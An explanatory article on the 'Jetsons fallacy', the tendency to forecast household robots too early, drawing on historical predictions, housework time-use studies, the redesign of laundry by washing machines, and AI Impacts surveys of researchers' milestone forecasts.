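# The Jetsons Fallacy: Why Everyday Tasks Take Longer to Automate Than Forecast

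## What is the Jetsons fallacy?

The Jetsons fallacy is the mistake of expecting machines to take over everyday physical work, such as cooking, cleaning and folding clothes, much sooner than they do. It is named after *The Jetsons*, an American animated sitcom by Hanna-Barbera that first aired on ABC in 1962 and is set in 2062. In the show, Jane Jetson presses buttons to make dinner and clean the rooms, and a robot maid, Rosey, does the remaining chores.

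Automation has nearly eliminated George's job as well. He pushes buttons at Spacely Space Sprockets and complains about overwork, but accounts of his hours differ. Matt Novak, who reviewed every episode of the original series, says in *His Boy Elroy*, a segment of the history programme BackStory, that George works three hours a day, three days a week. The segment also plays George's line about three-hour workdays killing him. The Conversation says he works one hour a day, two days a week, but names no episode. Smithsonian magazine's *Automating Hard or Hardly Automating* describes a February 1963 episode in which George is outraged at having worked "two full hours" the day before. The nine-hour week is better supported because dialogue backs it, but the scriptwriters evidently did not keep his hours consistent.

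*The Jetsons* was meant to be funny. Novak calls it a parody of 1950s futurism, and the premiere supports him. Smithsonian magazine's *Recapping “The Jetsons”* recounts that it opens with Jane strenuously exercising her fingers to keep fit for pushing buttons. The gadgets also keep breaking down. The fallacy is therefore named after a show that never made a serious forecast and is set in 2062, which is still in the future. The forecasts that have already failed came from people who seriously promised automatic homes by the year 2000 or earlier. Audiences still came to judge progress against the cartoon, and Novak traces the familiar complaint about missing jetpacks and flying cars to children who watched the reruns.

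### Two meanings of one name

"The Jetsons fallacy" is a loose label, not an established technical term, and it has also had another meaning. In a 2015 blog post, *The Flintstone Fallacy and the Jetsons Fallacy*, the sociologist Daniel Rigney used it for the assumption that technology advances quickly while society stays the same. The Jetsons have air cars and robot servants but live by the institutions of 1960s America. The Flintstone fallacy is the reverse, combining 1960s culture with stone-age tools. Rigney objects to both because technology and culture change together, though at different speeds. He draws on "cultural lag", William Ogburn's 1922 idea that institutions take time to adjust to new tools. Cities, for example, are still coping with the sprawl and traffic that followed the internal combustion engine.

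The cartoon illustrates Rigney's point well. Burrell (2021), in *Race, Class, and Rosey the Robot*, describes the Jetsons as a middle-class patriarchal family in space. Jane keeps house, and George has to travel to an office to press his button. In the post *Imagining the future* (2017), Policy Lab, a British government team that helps officials think about the long term, points out that Jane pays for her shopping in cash and George works with pen and paper. The team says this is because people picture the future by moving what they know forward in time.

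Rigney takes the robot maid for granted and asks why the household around it has not changed. The automation sense of the term, defined at the start, concerns when the robot maid will arrive. Rigney describes society lagging behind technology, whereas the automation sense describes one kind of technology lagging behind expectations. A person can easily make one mistake without the other. Someone who expected robot maids by 1990, but also foresaw that most married women would have paid jobs by then, was wrong only about the machines. Someone who expects the robot maid in 2100 and still imagines a housewife giving it orders may turn out to be wrong only about the society. From here on, "Jetsons fallacy" has only the automation sense.

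### Three claims inside the idea

People who invoke the Jetsons usually run together several claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that forecasters predict that everyday automation will arrive earlier than it does. Testing this requires dated forecasts of events specific enough that someone can later say whether they happened. Few people make such forecasts. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, is an exception. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews the dated predictions he made eight years earlier, including what he missed.

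Modern forecasts often give a median, the year by which a forecaster or a panel thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening. Suppose a forecaster gives a laundry-folding robot a 10% chance of being on sale by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2060. The median is 2035. If the robot goes on sale in 2041, the forecaster has made no obvious error, because half of the probability lay after 2035. Over many such forecasts, about half of the events should arrive after their medians, and the forecasts are too early as a group if well over half do. Even if an unbiased forecaster made ten independent forecasts, eight or more of the events would arrive after their medians by luck about 5% of the time. Forecasts about home robots are not independent, since a single obstacle, such as clumsy hands, can delay all of the robots, so ten late robots may be little more evidence of bias than one.

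Scoring these forecasts is also biased towards failures. Until a machine exists, anyone scoring forecasts of its arrival can only mark those whose dates have passed, and all of those were too early. A forecast made in 1990 that robot maids would arrive in 2050 can't be scored yet. A list of failed predictions about robot maids will therefore look damning however sensible forecasters were as a group.

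The claim that physical tasks lag behind software is separate from the Jetsons fallacy. It is about machines, and it could be true even if every forecaster had predicted it. It compares tasks that computers can do on a screen with ordinary tasks, meaning physical work that most adults do without special training, such as loading a dishwasher. Roboticists have long observed that perception and movement, which people find easy, are harder to automate than reasoning that people find hard. This is known as Moravec's paradox. A forecaster who knew of it in 1990, and who predicted strong chess programs in the 1990s and dish-loading robots in the 2040s, would have allowed for the lag and so would not have committed the fallacy.

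Early forecasts of home robots do not prove a lag either, because forecasters may be too hopeful about everything. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) named three technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected: self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. The first two are physical and the third is software. Within two years of her paper, chatbots were widely used, which is some evidence that the physical technologies were slower. That evidence is weak, because it rests on a single software case and such a list can quickly go out of date.

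The boldest claim is that the lag in physical work is evidence about general AI, meaning a system that can match people at nearly everything they do. People who agree on all the facts about robots can still disagree about this claim. Some hold that folding a shirt requires an understanding of the physical world that any general intelligence would need, so a machine that can't do it lacks something important. Others hold that motors, fingers and the data to train them are a separate engineering problem, and that a system could outthink people at desk work without being able to pick up a sock. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If "general AI" includes housework, any delay in home robots delays it by definition, but that delay is irrelevant if the term covers only desk work. Once the definition is fixed, the remaining question is how well skill at one kind of task predicts skill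 at the other, which can't be answered by counting late robots.

### Four stages that forecasts confuse

Whether a forecast was too early also depends on which event it predicted. "Robots will vacuum our homes within ten years" can refer to at least four events. A demonstration requires a machine to do the task only once, under conditions its makers chose. Reliable capability is much harder, because the machine must do the task at a stated success rate and speed in places new to it. Deployment means regular use by paying customers, so pilots with a few selected users do not count. Widespread use means that a large share of the households that could use the machine have one, though there is no natural threshold.

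The history of the robot vacuum cleaner shows how much a demonstration can differ from a working product. At the American exhibition in Moscow in 1959, RCA and Whirlpool showed a "Miracle Kitchen" with a vacuum cleaner that seemed to move over the floor by itself. Joe Maxwell, who had helped design the kitchen, explained decades later in Gizmodo's *The 1950s ‘Miracle Kitchen’ Of The Future Had Its Own Roomba* that a person sat behind a two-way mirror, watched the room and steered the vacuum cleaner and a moving dishwasher by radio. Longreads' *The Hidden Truth About the Cold War Roomba* (2014) links this hidden operator to the Moscow show.

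Roboticists call such remote control teleoperation. A person may drive the robot the whole time, as in the Miracle Kitchen, or take over only when it gets stuck. Teleoperation is a respectable technique when everyone knows about it, and a teleoperated machine might even be worth paying for. The 1959 machine showed that a motorised cleaner could cross a kitchen floor under radio control. It did not show automatic cleaning, because a person was watching and deciding what it should do. Visitors who thought it was automatic would have based their forecasts on a false assumption. According to Gizmodo, the exhibitors told audiences that the kitchen was coming soon.

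A robot vacuum cleaner had been shown in public without a hidden driver by May 1996, when the BBC programme *Tomorrow's World* featured a prototype from the Swedish manufacturer Electrolux. Electrolux began selling it in 2001 as the Trilobite, for around $1,500. It bumped into things, stopped short of walls and left small patches of floor dirty, and Electrolux later discontinued it. iRobot's Roomba followed in September 2002 and became the first commercially successful robot vacuum. By 2016 iRobot was claiming that robots made up 20% of vacuum-cleaner sales worldwide. The company had an interest in that figure, which measures share of sales rather than the share of homes with a robot vacuum.

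Now take an imaginary forecaster who said in 1990 that robots would vacuum homes within ten years.

| Stage | When the robot vacuum got there | "Within ten years", said in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1996 at the latest | Right |
| Reliable capability | No clear date; the machine of 2001 still missed patches | Wrong |
| Deployment | 2001 to 2002 | Wrong by a year or two |
| Widespread use | Still partial in 2016, at a fifth of sales by iRobot's count | Wrong by well over a decade |

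The same sentence can therefore be judged anything from fully correct to badly wrong, and a critic or an admirer can choose the row that suits them. The stages can also happen out of order. Electrolux sold the Trilobite before it was reliable in any strict sense. Dyson, by contrast, built a robot vacuum called the DC06 and showed it in 2001, but never sold it because the price would have been too high. In an essay for the science fiction magazine Locus, the critic Gary Westfahl names seven "Fallacies of Prediction". The first is to overlook this obstacle and assume that everyone in the future will be rich enough to afford whatever technology they want.

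The machines improved between those dates partly through better hardware and partly through better robot policies. A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into movements, repeatedly taking readings from cameras, bumpers or joints and sending commands to the motors. Much of the first Roomba's policy consisted of changing direction at obstacles and backing away from steep drops. From 2010, some rival machines mapped the room with a laser, which let them clean in straight lines instead of wandering at random as earlier models had. The policy in a newer robot is usually a neural network, which learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many are vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on images and text and can take instructions in words.

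Even a very good policy for a robot vacuum leaves most housework undone, because the machine does almost no manipulation, the moving and handling of objects with a robot's arms and hands. Somebody else still has to pick up the socks, lift the chairs and clean the stairs. Loading a dishwasher or folding a shirt is almost entirely manipulation, and so is most of what Rosey does all day. Smithsonian magazine's *Recapping ‘The Jetsons’* noted in its entry on the eighth episode that some people already owned a Roomba, but it still listed the humanoid home helper among the unfulfilled dreams, along with the flying car. The forecast that robots would do the housework had come true for vacuuming and for hardly any other chores.

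The distinction between deployment and widespread use is clearer in the cartoon than in many people's references to it. Golden Owens recounts in *Robotic Slaves and Where to Find Them* that the salesman in the premiere describes Rosey as "an old demonstrator model with a lot of mileage", so robot maids are evidently not new in 2062. They are also expensive, and the Jetsons end up with Rosey partly because they cannot afford one of the smarter models with a British or French accent. Robot maids have therefore been deployed in the world of the cartoon, but their widespread use may still be some way off.

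## What was promised for the automated home, and what did households get?

Companies presented most of the famous automated homes of the 1950s and 1960s without saying when households would have them. They built them for exhibitions and films to sell other things, and *At the push of a button* (Atkinson, 2016) describes several. Monsanto used its House of the Future, built at Disneyland in 1957, to show off plastics more than labour-saving machines. In a 1956 General Motors film, an oven in Frigidaire's "Kitchen of the Future" bakes a cake and puts the candles on it. The illustrator Fred McNabb, working for a company that made ball bearings, drew kitchens with conveyor-belt cookery and effortless laundry.

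Popular images of the automated home can't be judged right or wrong as forecasts. In September 1959 the Chicago Tribune ran a strip, reproduced in Paleo-Future's *Closer Than We Think! Robot Housemaid* (2007), about a robot that would cook, set the table and wash the dishes while floating on a cushion of air. The strip placed the robot in "your home of the future" but gave no year. Neil Ardley's children's book *Tomorrow's Home* (1981), discussed in Smithsonian Magazine's *My Robot Helper of Tomorrow*, has electronic servants that bring breakfast in bed and, on the same page, a home computer that displays the day's news and the child's mail.

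Novelists and screenwriters usually deny that they are forecasting. Westfahl (2009) notes in *Pitfalls of Prophecy* that science fiction writers repeatedly say they explore possible futures for entertainment or as food for thought. He attributes their occasional successes to the law of averages, since among thousands of predictions, a few will be right.

The film *1999 A.D.*, which Philco-Ford made in 1967, shows a family that uses a computer as its secretary, banker and teacher. The father works at an electronic screen, the son studies at home from a wall display, and the mother pushes buttons to get a whole meal in minutes. A newspaper account from that October, in Gizmodo's *Computer May Rule Household in 1999 A.D. (1967)*, described the kitchen computer as the future head of the household. The title gives a date against which the film's predictions can be checked, but Philco-Ford made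 appliances and had every reason to make the future look close, so the film is weak evidence of what anyone at the company believed.

### Predictions with a date

Other writers did name a year and seem to have meant it. *Mechanix Illustrated*, an American magazine for hobbyists, ran an article in the 1950s that promised readers robot "slaves" by 1965. The writer of the blog brainwagon remembers reading an old copy in 1970, when he was six, and wondering where his robot was.

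In Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists*, experts at the Stanford Research Institute pictured mechanical arms that would fetch, cook and serve food by 2000. Household robots would wash the dishes, vacuum the rugs, clean the windows and cut the grass. In 2000 a household could buy a robot lawn mower, but the robot vacuum cleaner was still a year away and nothing like the mechanical arms was close to being sold. The essay was more accurate about information, predicting that people would dial a code at home to call up the contents of libraries, which is a fair description of the early web. It also reported sceptics who were sure, wrongly, that remote shopping would fail. Their reason was that women like to get out of the house and handle the merchandise.

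In November 1968 *Mechanix Illustrated* published another forecast, an article by James R. Berry describing a single day, 18 November 2008. Terra Media's *Predictions from 1968* reprints parts of it. Berry thought the computer would be the most important item in the household and would track the bank balance, compute taxes, make travel reservations and order goods that the family had chosen on a screen. Families without a computer would reserve time on a city or regional machine and pay for it as they did for water. Much of this had happened by 2008, although people still did most of their shopping in shops. Berry also put the household computer in charge of preparing meals, gave his businessman an air-cushion car and cut the average working day to about four hours, but none of these predictions had come true.

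The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, took a more systematic approach. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This is meant to keep a persuasive speaker or a majority from swaying the rest, as often happens in meetings. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 replied, 35 of whom worked at RAND. Six panels of experts went through four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of only 14 or 15 people per panel returning each questionnaire. For each dated event, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave it a 50% chance of happening, then took the median.

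For the household, the automation panel forecast widespread use of robots "for refuse collection, as household slaves, as sewer inspectors, etc." The panel's list is ordered by median date, and this item falls between computers that make management decisions (1979) and a direct link between brain and computer (2010), so its median lay somewhere between those years. In their summary, however, Gordon and Helmer expected "many menial robot services" by 2000 and mentioned household robots only in a sketch of 2100. The forecast has failed if judged by the panel's date, but the date in the sketch is still most of a century away. The item is harder still to score because it combines three jobs, and a robot that inspects sewers needs different skills from one that clears the table.

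The RAND panels expected some technologies too early and others too late. They forecast automatic translating machines and a permanent Moon base by 1984, and a Mars landing and machines with high IQ scores by 2000. All of these forecasts were too early. But Gordon and Helmer put electronic home delivery of newspapers in their sketch of 2100, about a century after people began reading newspapers on the web. They also asked the automation panel about remedies for unemployment, including a law to protect household and service jobs from automation. The panel thought such a law undesirable, unlikely and of little or no use.

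### A hundred predictions at once

The best check on the period's forecasts is *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. A press report from the time, held in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, highlighted pocket telephones, home computers, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. The first two were in wide use by 2000.

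In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade all 100 forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45% passed. The four forecasts with the best grades included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, while the four with the worst included human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives. In his paper, Albright puts the success rate at about 80% for computers and communication and below half in every other field.

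Kahn and Wiener had written that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of such estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive by 2000, which Muehlhauser thinks is the more likely reading, they were hugely overconfident. He cautions that many of the forecasts were vague and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected, so it is hard to say whether 45% was a good score. Albright graded every item on the list, however dull or embarrassing, which gives it a great advantage over a collection of old magazine covers. The forecasts outside computing and communication did badly as a whole, so a failed promise about housework from the same years needs no special explanation.

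### Two talks in 1975

Two predictions made at a robotics workshop at Caltech in March 1975 went wrong in opposite directions. Caltech's *Speaking . . . Robotics* prints excerpts from both talks. Edward Fredkin, who had directed a large computing laboratory at MIT, said that a useful and economical household robot "could be made almost immediately". It would start with floors and perhaps the yard. A housewife would teach it by attaching a handle and vacuuming a room with it, and the robot would then try to do roughly the same on its own. In time it would learn that a sock on the floor belongs in the laundry room. Fredkin thought a company could sell about a million of them at $25,000 each. He expected setting the table and washing the dishes to be "a little hard" and making beds to be fairly easy.

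The first robot vacuum cleaner went on sale 26 years later. It cost far less than Fredkin's price, but it cleaned only the floors and did not pick up socks. Fredkin had put the tasks in a sensible order, except for the beds.

Stephen Coles of the Stanford Research Institute predicted that in 50 to 100 years, between 2025 and 2075, an intelligent computer would be able to communicate with people in "a respectable subset of natural language". ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, could already do much more than that. Coles thought his forecast was "not too far off base". He considered it riskier to claim, as he also did, that a computer which used the word "I" properly would be self-aware.

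Forecasters were often cautious about computers. In 1978 Arnold Kanarick, of the computer company Honeywell, told a Pennsylvania newspaper that it was not "too blue-sky" to expect a computer in the American home by 2000. Paleo-Future's *Computers in the Home by Year 2000 (1978)* (2008) reprints the interview. Shops were already selling personal computers when he said it, and by 2000 about half of American households had one. Atkinson recounts that Jim Sutherland, an engineer in Pittsburgh, had built a computer into his house in 1966. It kept the accounts, worked out the income tax, scheduled birthdays, reset the clocks and controlled the temperature, but it did not cook or clean. Ruth Sutherland hoped it would save time in the kitchen by handling the paperwork of scaling recipes and printing shopping lists.

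### Robots on sale, and a robot in every home

By 1983 several small companies were selling what *Popular Science* called personal robots, with names such as HERO, RB5X and B.O.B. The magazine's *An electric cow, a robot mailman, and other automatons we overestimated* quotes one of the inventors, who admitted that robots could not yet do anything that required "a great deal of mechanical or cognitive ability". That excluded nearly all the housework customers wanted a robot to do. The makers suggested using the robots to entertain guests and teach children instead.

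The next wave of optimism came in 2007, and its best-known article was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Gates (2007), in *A Robot in Every Home*, compared robotics with the computer industry of the mid-1970s. He imagined robots becoming "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives", and an illustration in the article included a robot that folds laundry. But he gave no year, and wrote that nobody could say when, or even whether, the industry would reach critical mass. He added that making robots sense their surroundings and react had been much harder than expected. He expected most home robots to be devices for specific tasks and only a few to look like people. Ten years later, Stewart (2017), in *What happened to the domestic robot revolution?*, called the article "a bold prediction" and said Gates had expected robots to cook, clean and do the laundry in the typical American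 home in the relatively near future. That is a firmer forecast than Gates made, and retelling a forecast this way can make it look like a failure even if its author missed no date.

The dates in Gates's article come from other people. South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication hoped to put a robot in every home in the country by 2013. Korean households did not come close, even counting robot vacuum cleaners. Associated Content (2007) reported an interview in which the roboticist Bruno Siciliano made a bolder forecast. He expected robots to be as common in homes as cars are in garages within about 20 years, and by about 2010 in South Korea and Japan. The ministry was promoting an industry, so its target expressed hope as much as belief and is weaker evidence about forecasters than Siciliano's estimate.

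Some household forecasts were good. In a June 1971 passage that Gizmodo reprints, the *Indiana Evening Gazette*, a Pennsylvania newspaper, listed robot vacuum cleaners among the appliances of the year 2000. It was off by a year. In 1964, Isaac Asimov imagined the World's Fair of 2014 and wrote that robots would exist but be "neither common nor very good". Gizmodo presented this caution as surprising, titling its article *Asimov's 2014 Predictions Were Shockingly Conservative*. Scientific American (2014) credits him with predicting household robots that each do a single job.

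| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanix Illustrated*, 1950s | Readers will own robot "slaves" | 1965 | Wrong |
| Gordon and Helmer's panel, 1964 | Widespread robots as "household slaves" and in other menial jobs | Median between 1979 and 2010 | Too early for homes |
| Asimov, 1964 | Robots exist but are neither common nor very good | 2014 | Right |
| Stanford Research Institute, 1966 | Arms that cook and serve; robots for dishes, floors, windows and grass | 2000 | Right for grass, nearly right for floors, otherwise wrong |
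| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 100 innovations in all fields | 2000 | About 45% right; computers and communication did best |
| Berry, 1968 | Home computer for money, travel and shopping; four-hour working day | 2008 | Largely right about the computer, wrong about the day |
| *Indiana Evening Gazette*, 1971 | Robot vacuum cleaners | 2000 | A year late |
| Fredkin, 1975 | Useful, economical household robot | "Almost immediately" | 26 years for floors |
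| Coles, 1975 | Computers that use natural language | 2025 to 2075 | Happened before the earliest date |
| Kanarick, 1978 | A computer in the American home | 2000 | Right, with years to spare |
| Gates, 2007 | Robots nearly everywhere in daily life | None | Cannot be scored |
| South Korean ministry, by 2007 | A robot in every home | 2013 | Wrong |
| Siciliano, 2007 | Home robots as common as cars | About 2010 in South Korea and Japan; about 2027 elsewhere | Wrong for 2010; 2027 not yet due |

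The predictions in the table are not a fair sample. Most survive because someone collected old visions of the future, and collectors like the ones that now look silly. But this selection is unlikely to explain the contrast within single sources. Time's experts, Berry and the two speakers at Caltech each addressed one audience on one occasion, and in each case the forecasts about information were more accurate, or more cautious, than the promises about physical work. The RAND panels are the exception. Their dates for translation, machine intelligence and household robots were all too early, so the rule that people expect too much of robots and too little of computers has been approximate from the start.

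### Did appliances reduce housework?

Many of these forecasts promised leisure as well as machines. Walter Cronkite's 1967 television programme about the home of 2001 cited a government report that forecast a 30-hour working week, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3D-TV, Automated Cooking and Robot Housemaids*. Papers Past records Kahn's worry that the amount of free time could be "catastrophic". Over the twentieth century, households got washing machines, vacuum cleaners, refrigerators and gas or electric stoves, though not robot maids. If machines free people from housework, these should already have done so.

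The sociologist Joann Vanek tested this in *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) by comparing American surveys from the 1920s and the 1960s. Women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. Time spent preparing food fell, but time spent on laundry rose, even though soap, hot water and machines had all improved. Vanek attributed the rise to families owning more clothes and washing them more often. Shopping, including travel, grew from under two hours a week to about a full working day.

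In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained that household machines removed a great deal of heavy labour. She estimated that a housewife in 1950 could produce alone the standard of health and cleanliness for which her counterpart in 1850 had needed three or four helpers. But middle-class families had lost their servants, and stoves and pipes had ended the wood-chopping and water-carrying that husbands and children used to do, so the remaining housework fell to one person.

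Standards rose at the same time. If a machine halves the time needed for a load of washing, but the family comes to expect a clean shirt every day instead of every other day, the family's weekly hours of laundry stay the same. The family gets cleaner clothes but no extra leisure.

Some work also came back into the home. Before electric washing machines were common, many urban families sent some or all of their washing to a commercial laundry or paid a laundress. The home machine was cheaper and more convenient, but it left the wife to do washing that the family had paid others to do. Cars had a similar effect on shopping. Grocers and other tradesmen had once delivered to the door, but by mid-century the housewife drove to the shop and brought the goods home herself.

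Vanek's comparison covers only full-time housewives, who became a smaller share of women over the century. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), the economist Valerie Ramey also used early time diaries, but estimated hours for the whole population. By her estimates, women of prime working age spent about 6 fewer hours a week on housework and family care in 1965 than in 1900, and a further 12 fewer by 2005. Men of the same ages spent about 13 more hours a week in 2005 than in 1900. Averaged over everyone, the time rose slightly over the century, even though households had acquired many new appliances.

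The average time women spend on housework can fall when more women take jobs, even if machines save no time. Vanek found that employed women did about 26 hours of housework a week, compared with about 55 for women without jobs. If both groups kept to those hours while the share of women with jobs rose from 20% to 50%, the average for all women would fall from 49.2 hours to 40.5.

Jonathan Gershuny and John Robinson compared British and American diaries in *Historical Changes in the Household Division of Labor* (1988). They found that women did substantially less housework in the 1980s than in the 1960s, even after accounting for jobs and children, and that men did a little more. Gershuny's longer British series, which begins with diaries from 1937, also supports Cowan's point about servants. Middle-class housewives did more housework in 1961 than before the war, and their hours had moved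 closer to those of working-class women, who had never had servants.

Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu make the strongest case for the machines in *Engines of Liberation* (2005). The paper cites a 1940s test in which a woman did a 38-pound load of laundry first by hand and then with electric equipment. The total time fell from eight and a half hours to less than two and a half. Washing went from four hours to 41 minutes, and ironing went from four and a half hours with old-fashioned irons to an hour and three-quarters with an electric one. In the paper's economic model, cheaper appliances account for more than half of the century's rise in married women's employment. *Engines of Liberation* also cites a series in which the weekly time for cooking, cleaning and laundry falls from 58 hours in 1900 to 18 in 1975. Ramey's estimates don't show nearly so steep a fall, and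 her diary evidence is the better guide to what people did.

The laundry test and Vanek's diaries are consistent, since the test measured the time per load and the diaries measured how long women spent on laundry in a week. Some households used the time saved to have cleaner clothes, some to take a paid job, and some to do without a servant. Cause is harder to establish. Women may have taken jobs because appliances had freed them, or families may have bought appliances because the wife had a job and could pay for them. Model results like those in *Engines of Liberation* depend on assuming that appliances were the main cause. Either way, someone who in 1920 had correctly forecast the spread of the electric washing machine would have needed a separate forecast about families to say how much free time it would bring.

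### How the washing machine changed the task

A person washing by hand carries and heats the water, soaks the clothes, rubs each garment against a board, wrings it out, rinses it, wrings it again and hangs it up. The work needs strong hands and constant small judgements about where the dirt is. A machine that copied it would have to pick up a wet shirt, find the collar and scrub it without tearing it.

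A washing machine moves the whole load about in water and detergent until the dirt comes loose. It then drains the water and spins the drum, which forces the remaining water out through the holes, so nobody has to wring anything. The machine doesn't need to identify individual items because it treats them all in the same way, which a person with a washboard could not do.

The rest of the household had to change as well. An automatic washing machine needs electricity, running water and a drain, which utilities and plumbers provided. Chemists developed detergents for it, and clothing companies sold fabrics that could withstand it. Somebody still has to collect and sort the clothes, load the machine, then unload and fold them, which means handling limp objects one at a time. Similarly, a dishwasher sprays hot water over the dishes, but a person still has to place them in the rack and put them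 away.

Much of the automation that households got came from machines that each did one task and looked nothing like a person. Whether these machines are robots depends on the definition. In January 2007 Mike, a blogger on Microsoft's developer site, responded to Gates's article by suggesting that washing machines, microwaves and cookers might count if a robot need not move about. By that definition, most homes in rich countries had several robots by the end of the twentieth century. People who complain that the robot maid never came are thinking of one machine that uses the same tools and rooms as people.

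A forecast that redesigns the task can still be wrong. In 1950 the science journalist Waldemar Kaempffert described the home of the year 2000 for *Popular Mechanics*. Thoughts on the Road's *Where Are Modern Miracles* (2006) summarises his account of the Dobson family, whose house is made of synthetic materials so that Mrs Dobson can clean it by hosing everything down. They have no dishwasher because their plates dissolve. This is quite sensible engineering, since a waterproof room is much easier to clean than an ordinary one and needs no robot maid. But Kaempffert overlooked how much families would have to give up, including carpets, wooden furniture, books on open shelves and plates they liked. The washing machine, by contrast, needed pipes and a socket, which people wanted anyway.

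Kaempffert correctly predicted that households like the Dobsons would buy some of their food partly cooked and frozen, and by 2000 frozen meals were ordinary. They saved a good deal of the labour that the Stanford experts had wanted to give to mechanical arms. A factory can cook the same dish thousands of times with fixed machinery, and the household only has to heat it. Nobody has found a comparable way to move tidying out of the home, because the things that need picking up are different every day and have to be put away where people live.

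## Do forecasts of physical tasks come out too early?

Collections of old predictions cannot show whether forecasts of physical tasks come out too early, because nobody knows which predictions the collectors left out. A fair test needs a fixed list of events, a group of people who all predict at a known time when each event will happen, and a record of every answer. Since 2016, a research project called AI Impacts has asked AI researchers for predictions on such a list. Most of the items are things a computer could do on a screen, but three of the original 32, including folding laundry, need a robot.

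### The same questions, four times

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, sent the first survey in 2016 to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 738 respondents for 2022, 2,778 for 2023 and 1,580 for a fourth survey. The team gathered the fourth set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The fourth survey's main results are about general AI and its risks, so the comparison of tasks here uses only the first three.

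*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys in detail. Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that a well-funded leading laboratory could build a system for it within a year. They were told to ignore whether any laboratory would want to. This is a lower bar than any of the four stages described earlier, since a task can be feasible in this sense before anyone has demonstrated it. It also makes the forecasts hard to score, because the lack of a machine that does the task could mean either that the forecast was wrong or that no well-funded laboratory tried to build one.

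In 2023, each researcher made forecasts for only four randomly chosen tasks, so a typical task received about 250 answers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The group's median forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

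People who give probabilities for fixed years make systematically later forecasts than people who give years for fixed probabilities, though both methods should produce the same date. In 2016, for example, researchers asked for the year in which AI would have an even chance of sorting unfamiliar images into classes said 2020. Others, asked for the chance that it would manage this by 2026, said 50%. This six-year difference from wording alone is larger than most of the errors we could hope to find in the laundry forecast.

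The respondents were also mostly answering outside their own field. They had published at general AI and machine-learning venues, where most roboticists don't publish, and questions were assigned at random, so a translation specialist might be asked when a robot would be able to fold laundry. In 2023 the team also invited researchers who had published at four more venues, but the median dates for folding laundry differed by only about three weeks between the old and new groups.

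### Laundry, running and Lego

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the essayist Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 medians and graded them. His list shortens the questions, and his short version of the laundry question is misleading. It describes the milestone as folding laundry "as well as the best humans", but Grace and colleagues' reprint shows that researchers answered a question about folding it "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The original question asks for less skill but adds a requirement of speed, and people who fold clothes for a living are quick. It also concerns work in a shop, where employees mostly handle clean stock in known sizes, whereas a household robot would have to deal with whatever came out of the dryer.

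The other two original physical tasks were for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets, and for robot hardware not built specially for the task to assemble any Lego set from the pieces and instructions. In 2023 the team added a fourth, installing the electrical wiring in a new house, given a one-sentence instruction and the information a human electrician would get.

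The table lists these alongside five of the other milestones. For 2023, it shows only whether the group's median fell within ten years, which it did for all but six of the survey's 39 tasks.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | 2023 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | | | |
| Fold laundry like a median shop employee | 2021 to 2022 | 2027 | By 2033 | No robot known to match shop staff on both speed and quality |
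| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | By 2033 | Robots reached the necessary pace in 2026 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | By 2033 | No known case |
| Wire a new house | Not asked | Not asked | After 2033 | No known case |
| **Not physical** | | | | |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2019, in Alexander's grading |
| Beat the best players at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | By 2033 | Still unmet in 2023 |
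| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2023, in Alexander's grading |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2021, in Alexander's grading |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2025, by a developer's own report |

The 2016 group's median forecast for laundry was too early. Its date passed about five years ago, and although robots have since folded plenty of clothes in demonstrations, they have not met a standard that includes the speed of shop staff. Many well-funded companies have worked on folding, so a lack of effort by rich laboratories is a poor explanation for the delay. However, the delay was still within the range that the group thought possible. Alexander found that by 2023 only the *Angry Birds* milestone had passed the date by which the group was 90% sure of it without being met.

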